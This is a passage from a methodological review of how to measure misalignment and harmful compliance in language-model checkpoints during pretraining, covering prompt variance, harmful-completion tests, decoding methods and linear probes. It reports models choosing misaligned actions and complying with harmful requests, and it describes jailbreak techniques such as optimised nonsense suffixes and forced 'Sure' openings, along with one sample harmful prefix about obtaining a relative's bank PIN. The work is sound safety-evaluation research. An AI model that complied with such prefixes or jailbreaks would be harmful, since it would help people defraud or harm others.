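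The researchers based their synthetic documents on the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts. They wrote none for the 1,503 textbook scenarios, so these test whether the effect carries over to new situations. Every model received each scenario in eight prompts, which combined four layouts with both orders of the options. The table gives the average misalignment rates, with the standard error across the eight prompts in percentage points.

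| Base model | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% ± 2 | 39.6% ± 2 |
| Filtered | 30.9% ± 1 | 21.7% ± 1 |
| Added misalignment text | 50.8% ± 1 | 40.1% ± 1 |
| Added alignment text | 9.2% ± 1 | 5.9% ± less than 0.5 |

The same researchers did use exemplars when testing the finished assistants' knowledge and reasoning. They used up to 25, choosing the number that suited the models as a group.

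### Comparing the effects with the prompt spread

On the article scenarios, the standard deviation across the prompts is about 5.7 points for the unfiltered model and 2.8 points for the others, calculated by multiplying the standard errors in the table by √8. These figures are rough because the published errors are rounded to whole points.

The next table compares each of the other three models with the unfiltered one on the article scenarios. Assuming the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points with eight prompts and 6.3 points with one prompt chosen separately for each model.

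| Compared with the unfiltered model | Difference | Standard errors, eight prompts | Standard errors, one prompt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −13.8 points | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Added misalignment text | +6.1 points | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Added alignment text | −35.5 points | 15.9 | 5.6 |

The effect of the added alignment text would be clear with almost any choice of prompt. With one prompt per model, the effect of filtering would be borderline, and the effect of the added misalignment text would be indistinguishable from noise. The misalignment text's effect also depends on the questions, since it shrinks to half a point on the textbook scenarios.

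Both models in each comparison received the same eight prompts, so some of the prompt effect cancels out and the real errors are probably smaller. Calculating the difference between the models for each prompt would show how much smaller, but the published table gives only each model's own spread.

The spread across prompts also combines the effects of option order and layout. If a model picks the misaligned action 50% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, in all four layouts, the standard deviation across the eight prompts is 5.3 points and the standard error is 1.9, about the same as for the unfiltered model. Yet every layout gives 45% once the two orders are averaged. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position of the models in the study, so its larger error may come mostly from option order. Averaging the two orders within each layout and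 then comparing the four layouts would show whether it does.

None of these errors covers chance differences between training runs. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000 to train, so the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs with different seeds. They used several prompts and checkpoints to allow for variation, but neither shows how much two runs on the same data would differ. A 6-point difference could be partly due to this variation between runs.

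### Eight prompts with most of their text in common

The four layouts are very similar. They differ in whether the heading "Options:" appears, whether the request for a letter comes before or after the options, and how one version words that request. All four use the same scenario, the same two actions and the same opening sentence, which tells the model it is an AI.

Some prompts made the models strongly favour one option because of its position, and the researchers preferred prompts with little of this bias. This selection is sensible for estimating a misalignment rate, but it probably makes the spread smaller than it would be for a wider range of prompts.

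Tice and colleagues tested finished assistants with different system prompts, which are general instructions placed before the user's message. The results show how much a larger change in wording can matter. The table gives misalignment rates on the article scenarios, again averaged over eight prompts.

| Assistant | No description | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
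|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model after assistant training | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.1% | 29.6% | 18.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15.2% | 13.6% | 13.3% |

One sentence lowered Llama 2's rate by 25 points, from 44.1% to 18.8%, but the standard deviation across the eight prompts in each column was at most about 2 points. Someone who looked at only one column's prompts would conclude that wording hardly matters for this model.

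Describing the models as AI assistants in the system prompt also changed which one looked safer. Llama 2's misalignment rate was 9 points higher than that of the unfiltered model's assistant version without the description, and 11 points lower with it. The ranking of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also reversed. These reversals are interactions between prompt and model, and averaging over the eight layouts does not remove them.

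Assistant training teaches models to take system prompts into account, so base models may react less to them. But base models can react strongly to a description of the speaker, as Pythia 12B did to Vicuna's description of an assistant.

### Misalignment rates during midtraining

Tice and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps during midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. That stage lasted about 11,900 steps, so each curve has around seven points, starting with the end of ordinary pretraining. The paper plots a line for each of the eight prompts and one for their average, and separately plots how much the models favoured the first option. This presentation is good because readers can check whether scores on the different prompts rise and fall together.

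Most models reached their final misalignment rate early in midtraining. The rate for the model with added misalignment text unexpectedly fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, even though misalignment documents made up the same share of its data as before. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup and had no explanation.

Several other things changed when midtraining began:

- The data now included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which the researchers added to make the models familiar with the format of the test.
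- About half of the data came from a new, higher-quality collection of text.
- The longest passage the model could process grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.
- The learning rate, which had fallen to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining, rose again to 0.000225, about 19 times as high.

The multiple-choice questions make the curves especially hard to interpret. A model that can't yet connect the letters with the actions will choose by position, which pulls its misalignment rate, averaged over both answer orders, towards 50%. Learning the format can then change this rate even if the model's preferences stay the same.

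Tice and colleagues suspected that chance had a similar effect on a personality test in which half of the options for each question showed a given trait. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism. They thought this was because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

However, learning the format can't easily explain why the rate fell in the model with added misalignment text. The rate ended at 51%, so before the fall the model must already have been using the content of the options in some scenarios. Better use of the letters should have moved the rate further from 50%, but it moved closer. The multiple-choice questions might instead have trained the model to pick whichever option looks like the correct answer to an exam question. The higher learning rate or the new text could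 also be responsible.

Comparing different models at the same point in training is safer because they all received the same multiple-choice data. The researchers trained two more models from the unfiltered model's final pretraining checkpoint, adding synthetic documents only during midtraining. They made another pair by training the finished unfiltered base model on 1 billion more tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. The table shows the resulting misalignment rates.

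| When the synthetic documents were added | Alignment, article | Alignment, textbook | Misalignment, article | Misalignment, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 5.9% | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 73.5% | 67.9% |

The unfiltered model's rate on article scenarios was 44.7%, and the last billion tokens either lowered it by 44 points or raised it by 29. A billion tokens is only about an eighth of the training between two midtraining checkpoints. The argument against single-prompt tests depends on the assumption that prompt sensitivity changes a lot compared with the behaviour under study. That assumption would be hard to defend for changes in behaviour this large, at least with prompts as similar as the eight used here. But half of the text in that last billion tokens was about how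 AI systems behave in situations like those in the test. Ordinary pretraining data has no such concentration of relevant text, so behaviour probably changes much less between most checkpoints.

### Finishing a harmful text

Maini and colleagues instead turned harmful requests into the beginnings of texts. An invented example is "The easiest way to get an elderly relative to reveal her bank PIN by text message is to". A base model can continue this without exemplars or speaker labels. The researchers present the method as a way to monitor safety during pretraining, but their published results are for finished base models with 1.7 billion parameters.

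The method avoids much of the difficulty of separating following from refusing, because the text contains no request. It measures whether the model continues a text whose opening already leads toward harm, which is different from measuring refusal. A model could score badly and still refuse a direct request from a user, or score well because it changes the subject.

A language model trained to recognise harmful text judges the continuations. Its instructions exclude answers that are vague, very short or harmless, and those that only discuss the harmful behaviour. If the prompt requests a program, the answer must include actual code to count. These rules prevent the judge from counting a rambling answer as a successful attack, but they also mean that a checkpoint too weak to write a clear and detailed answer will look safe.

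Maini and colleagues do not report how much their results vary with the wording of the openings. The 33-point difference between their two base models (44% against 11%) is nearly six times the largest standard deviation across prompts in the two-action test. This comparison is only a rough guide, because generated text may be more or less sensitive to wording than a choice between two letters.

The individual parts of the safety data had smaller effects. Maini and colleagues measured these effects after the models had instruction training and then further training on mathematics problems.

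| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Each addition lowered the rate by 5 to 10 points. To decide whether moral lessons are worth including, a developer has to detect a difference of about 5 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation across prompts for the unfiltered model in the two-action test. The figures in the table also aren't comparable with the 44% and 11% for base models, because the later training changed the models.

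### Why the two baselines differ

*Beyond Safe Data* uses the same collection of unfinished harmful texts, and its ordinary base model has the same size and architecture as Maini and colleagues'. Yet the attack success rate was 9.89% for its model, compared with 44% for theirs. The paper doesn't discuss the gap, but several differences between the studies could have contributed.

The most obvious difference between the two models is their training data. The 9.89% model was trained on 100 billion tokens, all from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. The 44% model was trained on about six times as much text, which also included computer code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The additional text may have made harmful continuations more likely, or made the model better at writing them.

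Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's ability affects its measured safety. After assistant training, the model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 47.6% on six tests of knowledge and common sense. SafeLM, the published model from Maini and colleagues' project, averaged 51.7%, which *Beyond Safe Data* attributes to its longer training. A weaker model is more likely to produce harmful text that is too vague for a strict judge to count.

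The judges may also have differed. The table with the 9.89% result doesn't list the judge or the decoding settings. *Beyond Safe Data* used GPT-5.4-mini to judge its attacks on finished assistants, with much looser instructions that count any sign of willingness to help. Using those instructions for the base models should have raised the rate, so they can't explain why it was so low.

The choice of measure can produce gaps of this size. In the same study, researchers attacked the ordinary assistant by adding optimised nonsense text to harmful requests, then scored its responses in two ways. On one set of requests, 89.9% of the responses contained no standard refusal phrase, but GPT-5.4-mini judged only 21.2% to be harmful. On another set, 33.9% contained no refusal phrase and 35.7% were judged harmful.

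The difference in training seems the most likely main cause, but confirming this would require running both base models through the same test with the same judge and decoding settings. If the amount of training is the main cause, the measured rate in an ordinary run could rise from roughly 10% at 100 billion tokens to over 40% at 600 billion only because the model had become a better writer. A developer monitoring the run might mistakenly think that the later data was making the model less safe.

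The form of the test also matters for the safer models in *Beyond Safe Data*. Their pretraining data contained a short verdict of safe or unsafe after every passage of up to about 100 words, and the text ended after an unsafe verdict. These models can therefore begin a harmful text, label it unsafe and stop, which counts as a success for safety in the completion test.

A few-shot probe might miss this ability. If its exemplars contained ordinary responses without verdicts, the model might copy that pattern, leaving out the verdict and failing to stop. Adding verdicts to the exemplars would have the opposite problem, because the prompt would suggest the behaviour that the test is supposed to find.

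### When to add safety data

Sam and colleagues used the same completion test to compare models that began receiving safety data at different points in a 600-billion-token training run. Their results depend on both the training and the decoding method.

With ordinary sampling, software picked each token at random from the ten most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities, and stopped after 256 tokens. The other method, SafeBeam, relies on a special tag that the researchers had inserted at random places in harmful training text. It works as follows:

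1. The software keeps ten partial continuations of the text and extends each with several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended version, it calculates how probable the harm tag would be as the next token.
3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the ten most probable continuations and repeats the process.

The table shows which start times, as a share of the run, gave the safest models in four kinds of test.

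| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unfinished harmful texts | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training, harmful requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with optimised nonsense text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

A developer who tested base models with ordinary sampling would delay the safety data, while one who used SafeBeam would include it from the start, even if both measured their models accurately. SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned to connect the tag with harmful text, and starting early gives the model more time to learn this. In support of this, Sam and colleagues found that linear probes could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in models with an earlier start, especially when the data included tags. However, this explanation doesn't account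 for the last row, where SafeBeam worked better with a later start.

The effect of the decoding method, like that of the prompt, can therefore depend on how a model was trained. If changing the decoding method shifted every model's score by the same amount, the best start time would be the same with both methods. Keeping the method fixed makes checkpoints easier to compare, but the result applies only to that method.

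SafeBeam would also be hard to use to track a single training run. In the model with a 60% start, the tag first appears after 360 billion tokens. Until then, the tag's probability is meaningless, so SafeBeam discards continuations more or less arbitrarily. A curve measured with SafeBeam could drop sharply once the tags appear, partly because the decoding method has started to work.

The study plots the base models' attack success rates with bands that reflect only the variation across five repetitions of random sampling. SafeBeam's results have no bands because it always produces the same output for a given text. The plots don't show how much either set of rates would change with different openings or another training run. Models that start receiving safety data earlier also receive more of it. Sam and colleagues point out, however, that more safety data didn't consistently make the models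 safer, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own.

The study compared finished runs, so its results don't show whether a test partway through training would have identified the best time to start adding safety data. Finding out would require testing each run's saved checkpoints and checking whether the early scores predicted the final ranking. A developer using such scores to decide when to add safety data would have to test with the decoding method planned for the finished model.

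## Ways to depend less on one prompt

A developer who improves a prompt still depends on that one prompt. BOSE made early checkpoints' scores steadier, and contextual calibration corrects for a prompt's bias towards particular answers, but neither shows whether different exemplars would have produced the same curve. Developers can instead average over many prompts, take the best of several scores, fine-tune every checkpoint before testing it, merge neighbouring checkpoints, or examine the model's activations. These methods reduce different errors, and most of them change what the score measures.

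### A shared prompt set

Giving every checkpoint the same varied set of prompts and averaging the results reduces the prompt-by-checkpoint interaction and the residual noise. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of independent prompts, P, for a chosen standard error, SE:

P = 2(σ²_γ + σ²_ε) / SE²

With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 4 points for the interaction and 2 for the residual, the number of prompts P is 40 / SE². Halving the standard error from 2 points to 1 takes four times as many prompts, 40 instead of 10.

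If a measured change has a standard error of 2 points, it must be at least about 4 points to pass the usual 95% test. If the true change is exactly 4 points, the measured change will fall short about half the time. For it to pass four times out of five, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points.

| True change | Prompts to detect it half the time | Prompts to detect it four times out of five |
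|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 4 |
| 5 points | 7 | 13 |
| 2 points | 40 | 79 |

Adding moral lessons to Maini and colleagues' pretraining data lowered the attack success rate by about 5 points. If their test had the same variances as this example, a developer would need about 13 prompts to detect that effect reliably.

A developer can run a small pilot instead of assuming the variances. The developer tests about ten prompts on two checkpoints, calculates each prompt's change in score between them, and takes the standard deviation s of those changes. The number of prompts needed is (s / SE)², where SE is the target standard error. Ten changes give only a rough estimate of s, so it is safer to use more prompts than the formula gives. The prompts must also differ in more than the order of the same exemplars.

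Testing forty prompts with 200 harmful requests each would require 8,000 responses per checkpoint. Another design divides the 200 requests among the forty prompts, five to each, and keeps the same pairing at every checkpoint. This requires only 200 responses per checkpoint, the same as a single prompt. In the example, the interaction variance falls to a fortieth while the residual variance stays the same, so the standard error is √(2 × (16/40 + 4)), or 3.0 points, compared with 6.3 for one prompt. However, five requests give little information about how any individual prompt behaves.

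*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to test base models as software agents, which run commands and edit files to fix real bugs. Its method, ASAP, gives every base model the same first three steps from another model's attempt at each task, and the base model continues from there. The paper also compares four text layouts on 100 tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that fixed the bug.

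| Layout | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% | 10.3 points |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% | 9.0 points |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% | 11.0 points |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% | 9.0 points |

The layout changed each model's score by more than 27 points but changed the gap between the two models by only 2. A prompt choice can therefore have a large effect on scores but little effect on the gap, in which case even one shared prompt would give a fair comparison. The number of example steps seemed to affect the gap more. It was 4 points with no steps and 9 with three, though on 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only two finished base models, and an early checkpoint might not be able to handle all four layouts.

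### Choosing prompts in advance

The calculation holds only if the developer chooses the prompts before seeing their results. Suppose a model's behaviour hasn't changed between two checkpoints, and a developer tries eight prompts and reports the one with the largest rise. In the running example, a single prompt's measured change has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the reported rise will average about 9 points. At least one of the eight prompts will also show a statistically significant change, up or down, about a third of the time.

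Choosing the prompt with the smoothest curve can also mislead, because it favours prompts whose curves don't show real reversals. Developers who need to try out prompts can do so on an earlier training run, then keep the chosen set unchanged for the new one.

Developers should report the spread of the changes across prompts along with the average change. If refusals rise by 9, 10, 10 and 11 points on four prompts, the average rise is 10 points with a standard error of 0.4. If the changes are −10, 0, 20 and 30 points, the average is the same but the standard error is 9. In the second case, the developer should check what the prompts with large rises have in common, such as a refusal exemplar. The spread of the scores at each checkpoint doesn't show how much the changes vary, because prompts can have very different scores and still show the same change.

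### Taking the best of several scores

Some developers test a model in several ways and keep the highest score. SII and Xinxu AI did this while training the base model 801-30B-A3B, as they report in *No Second Run* (2026). They tested checkpoints with few-shot prompts, with prompts that had no exemplars, and by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. For each benchmark, they kept the best result at each checkpoint. On HumanEval, a coding test, the ranking of the methods changed during training, so a curve from any single method would partly have reflected how well that method suited the model at the time.

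Taking the best score across methods makes sense when measuring a capability, because a model that solves a problem in one format can solve it, even if it fails in another. But the best score is also inflated by chance: if three methods measure the same ability and differ only by chance, the best of the three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high. If this standard deviation falls from 10 points at an early checkpoint to 4 at a late one, the best score will overstate the early result by an average of 8.5 points and the late one by 3.4. A model whose ability hasn't changed would then appear to decline by about 5 points.

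The number of attempts also has to be the same for every model. When *No Second Run* compared seven base models, it reported Gemma 4's best result from several prompts and methods because that model was particularly sensitive to them. Choosing the best result could only raise Gemma 4's score, and it still came last.

Refusal is a tendency, so the average refusal rate over a stated set of prompts measures it better than the maximum does, even though the average depends on which prompts are in the set. The maximum shows that the model can refuse, but not how readily it does. For example, when researchers forced the Olmo 3 7B base model to open with "I'm sorry", it refused nearly every unsafe request, but also most of the safe ones.

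Reporting the highest rate across prompts can be appropriate for harmful compliance, because an attacker can choose the prompt that works best. The same model gave harmful responses about twice as often when it was forced to open with "Sure," and a developer worried about misuse may care more about that higher rate.

### Fine-tuning every checkpoint

Light fine-tuning gives every checkpoint the same short round of instruction training before the test, so the tester can make requests directly, without exemplars. This should reduce the error that arises when an early checkpoint doesn't treat a prompt as a request.

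The developers of 801-30B-A3B fine-tuned 23 checkpoints in this way. Their training data contained 6.33 billion tokens, about 95% of it mathematics, science and code and the rest general instruction following. They went through the data twice for 13 earlier checkpoints, which were worse at following instructions, and once for 10 later ones, and ranked the two groups separately. Fine-tuning all 23 took about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the number used in pretraining.

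Fine-tuning changed the checkpoints' ranking. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best base score came third after fine-tuning, while the sixth-best came first. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the average base score stayed around 65, while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and found that the models' ranking didn't change. The two studies differ in several ways.

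| | *No Second Run* | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 23 checkpoints of one run, in two groups | Four finished base models |
| Range of base scores | 2.7 points (earlier group) and 1.2 (later group) | 27.1 points |
| Tests before and after fine-tuning | Different sets of benchmarks | The same 500 software tasks |
| Rank correlation, before and after | 0.80 (earlier group) and 0.44 (later group) | 1.00 |

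The results probably differ mainly because of the range of scores. When ten checkpoints lie within 1.2 points of each other, small errors in either test can reorder them, whereas a model that starts 27 points behind is unlikely to catch up. The different benchmarks could also explain some of the reordering, because a checkpoint may be relatively better at the skills in the second set. Chance in the fine-tuning could also contribute, because the developers of 801-30B-A3B fine-tuned each checkpoint only once.

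*MaP*, the study that averaged weights and sampled answers repeatedly, supports the idea that errors in the base scores matter. Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models that differed only in their learning rates over the last tenth of pretraining, then gave them the same fine-tuning. When they used one answer per question, half of the 66 pairs ranked in the opposite order on base and fine-tuned scores, no better than guessing. When they instead estimated the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, 15 pairs were reversed.

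The published scores in *No Second Run* also suggest that its base tests were less informative than its fine-tuned tests. In the later group, the checkpoint with more pretraining had the higher base score in 29 of the 45 pairs, but the higher fine-tuned score in 43. Chance in the fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a regular rise. More pretraining should improve mathematics and coding, so the regular rise is a sign that the fine-tuned tests were informative.

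Fine-tuning can change how far apart models score even when it doesn't change their ranking. In Qin and colleagues' study, the ranking stayed the same, but the two weakest models gained about 12 points and the two strongest about 3, which reduced the range from 27 points to 19. Some of the original gap may have come from how well each model handled the test's format.

### Whether fine-tuning overwrites the behaviour

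Qin and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the model under test. This is a bigger problem for safety than for mathematics, because a few examples can teach a model to refuse. For instance, instruction training with safety examples almost erased the difference between Maini and colleagues' two base models.

*DANGERLENS* (2026) suggests that this can take little training. It fine-tuned one copy of each of three Qwen1.5 models on safe responses, and another copy first on harmful responses and then on the safe ones. Each stage was a single pass over 1,000 examples. The two copies ended up behaving alike, so the study looked for remaining differences in their activations and in how they reacted to later harmful training.

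Fine-tuning doesn't always remove such differences, which persisted in Tice and colleagues' models and in Wen and colleagues' two Olmo 3 checkpoints. Whether they persist probably depends on how directly the fine-tuning data teaches the tested behaviour.

A developer could therefore leave refusals and safety examples out of the data. Models can still refuse after such training, as An and Kim's did. But harmless data can make a model more harmful, as Fraser and colleagues found, and the result varies with the training seed. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points and each checkpoint is fine-tuned once, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 5.7 points from the seed alone. That is almost as large as the 6.3 points from using one shared prompt in the worked example. Fine-tuning each checkpoint three separate times, with different seeds, would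 lower the error from the seed to 3.3 points.

Another possibility is to measure how quickly a checkpoint learns to refuse, instead of where it ends up. *No Second Run* uses a measure of this kind, called learning aptitude, to compare different models on ordinary skills. It fits a line to the scores during fine-tuning:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ the amount at the first test, b the score at that point, and k the number of points gained each time the data grows tenfold. The amount of data needed to reach a target score s* is N₀ × 10^((s* − b)/k).

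Suppose one checkpoint refuses 20% of harmful requests at the first test and gains 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data, while another refuses 40% and gains 15. The first needs 100 times the initial data to reach 80%, and the second needs about 460 times. The second checkpoint looks safer at first but is harder to train to refuse. Both might look equally safe after a full round of assistant training. This use of the method is untested, and the gains must shrink as refusal rates approach 100%.

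Fine-tuned models are also sensitive to the prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*) trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of tasks. Even with training methods meant to make models less sensitive to wording, the gap between the best and worst prompt templates was 40–57% of performance.

Training with several templates helped the smaller models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Varied templates are therefore worth using in light fine-tuning, but the test afterwards still needs a set of prompts.

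Few-shot prompts can work better than fine-tuning when the base model is strong. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.66 with four exemplars and 0.63 after ordinary instruction training with one template per dataset. Llama 3.2 1B, however, scored 0.19 with exemplars and 0.48 after training. If checkpoints follow the same pattern, fine-tuning will help most at early checkpoints, where few-shot probes are least reliable.

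### Merging checkpoints and sampling repeatedly

Merging checkpoints reduces fluctuations in the weights themselves. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), Inclusion AI's technical report on its Ling 2.0 models, describes using the method from *MaP* to monitor pretraining. The developers test a merge of several recent checkpoints, while training continues from the latest unmerged one.

*MaP* treats each checkpoint's weights as an ideal value plus random noise. If the noise has variance v and an average correlation of ρ between checkpoints, merging N of them reduces the variance to

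(v / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Averaging five checkpoints cuts the variance to a fifth of the original if their noise is uncorrelated, and to 60% if the correlation is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that the correlation is close to zero when checkpoints are billions of tokens apart. These reductions apply to noise in the weights, though, and the noise in a score may not shrink by the same amount.

Merging more checkpoints doesn't always make the scores steadier. Wang and colleagues compared merges of 4, 8 and 12 checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart. By their measure of how consistently scores rose, merging 8 checkpoints worked best on seven of the 14 benchmarks, merging 12 worked best on four benchmarks, and merging 4 worked best on three.

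Averaging the scores of recent checkpoints would be a simpler way to smooth a curve, but Wang and colleagues object that this average lags behind when a model is improving quickly. A merged model can score higher than any of the checkpoints in it, partly because merging has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. Merging suits Ling 2.0 particularly well because its developers kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and merged 32 checkpoints to make each final model. A merged checkpoint therefore resembles what they would release if training stopped.

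For other runs, the merged model may behave differently from any checkpoint the developer has. Merging could also hide a real but brief fall in refusals, like the swings in Olmo 3. A poorly chosen prompt would still weaken a test of the merged model in the same way.

The second part of the method is repeated sampling, which Ling 2.0's developers scored with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Like taking the maximum over prompts, this is better for measuring capabilities than tendencies. A model that complies with a harmful request in 30% of attempts has a 99.7% chance of complying at least once in 16 attempts, so its Pass@16 would barely rise if its compliance rate doubled. Averaging the 16 responses would show the change and reduce the variance from sampling to a sixteenth of that of a single response.

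Pass@k is also unsuitable for tests with a fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues found that on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, τ, their measure of how steadily scores rise, fell from 0.91 when they used the model's single most probable answer to 0.30 with Pass@4, because a model can often guess correctly in four attempts. In a two-option misalignment test, random guessing would produce at least one misaligned choice in four attempts 94% of the time.

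Under the cost formula in *MaP*, 16 samples cost only about 11.5 times as much as one, because the software has to process the full prompt only once. For a refusal probe, spending the same money on more prompts would usually be better, because new prompts reduce both the interaction and the sampling noise.

Ling 2.0's developers also kept benchmarks whose scores were stable during training and agreed with results after assistant training, and adapted others with exemplars or a fill-in-the-blank format. Agreement with later results is a useful criterion for a safety test too, but stability is a riskier one.

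### Linear probes for harmfulness

A linear probe separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations rather than its answers, so it needs no exemplars and works even on a checkpoint that can't follow instructions. However, it shows only whether the activations contain information that separates the two groups. A model could process harmful requests differently and still answer them.

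The probe may also be picking up on words that have little to do with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on assistants from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same datasets as their training examples, but far less accurate on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 99.4% to 0%, classifying every harmful request in the new dataset as harmless.

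A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still classed most of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests without changing their meaning, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to recognise typical phrasing. They also wrongly flagged as harmful 40–80% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, which contain alarming words.

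This weakness matters even more for a series of checkpoints, because an untrained network already produces different activations for different words, and a probe can use those differences. Wang and colleagues tested only finished assistants, but Maruyama and Pace report in an exploratory post that probes on Olmo 3 7B separated harmful from harmless requests well even near the start of training. The probes did considerably worse when the test requests used different vocabulary. A high score at an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the model represents harm.

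Base models seem to represent more than individual words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models using *XSTest*, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. He tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't been trained on, and measured the chance that it would score a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. On this measure, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On a separate collection of prompts, their advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

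Tsatsos also applied the probes, without retraining, to two models developed from each base model, one with general assistant training and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction in the activations that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. A developer might be able to train one probe and reuse it on neighbouring checkpoints. But an early checkpoint could differ much more from a late one than a base model does from the assistant trained from it, so a fall in the reused probe's score could come from a shift in the activations alone.

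Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids that problem. To show what pretraining has added, the developer should compare each probe's results with those of a text-only classifier and a probe on the untrained model, using safe and unsafe requests with similar vocabulary and structure. The developer should also vary the text around each request, since *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* found that rankings based on linear probes can depend almost entirely on that text. Even a well-controlled probe would not measure refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* describes models that refuse less even though a probe can still detect harmful requests.
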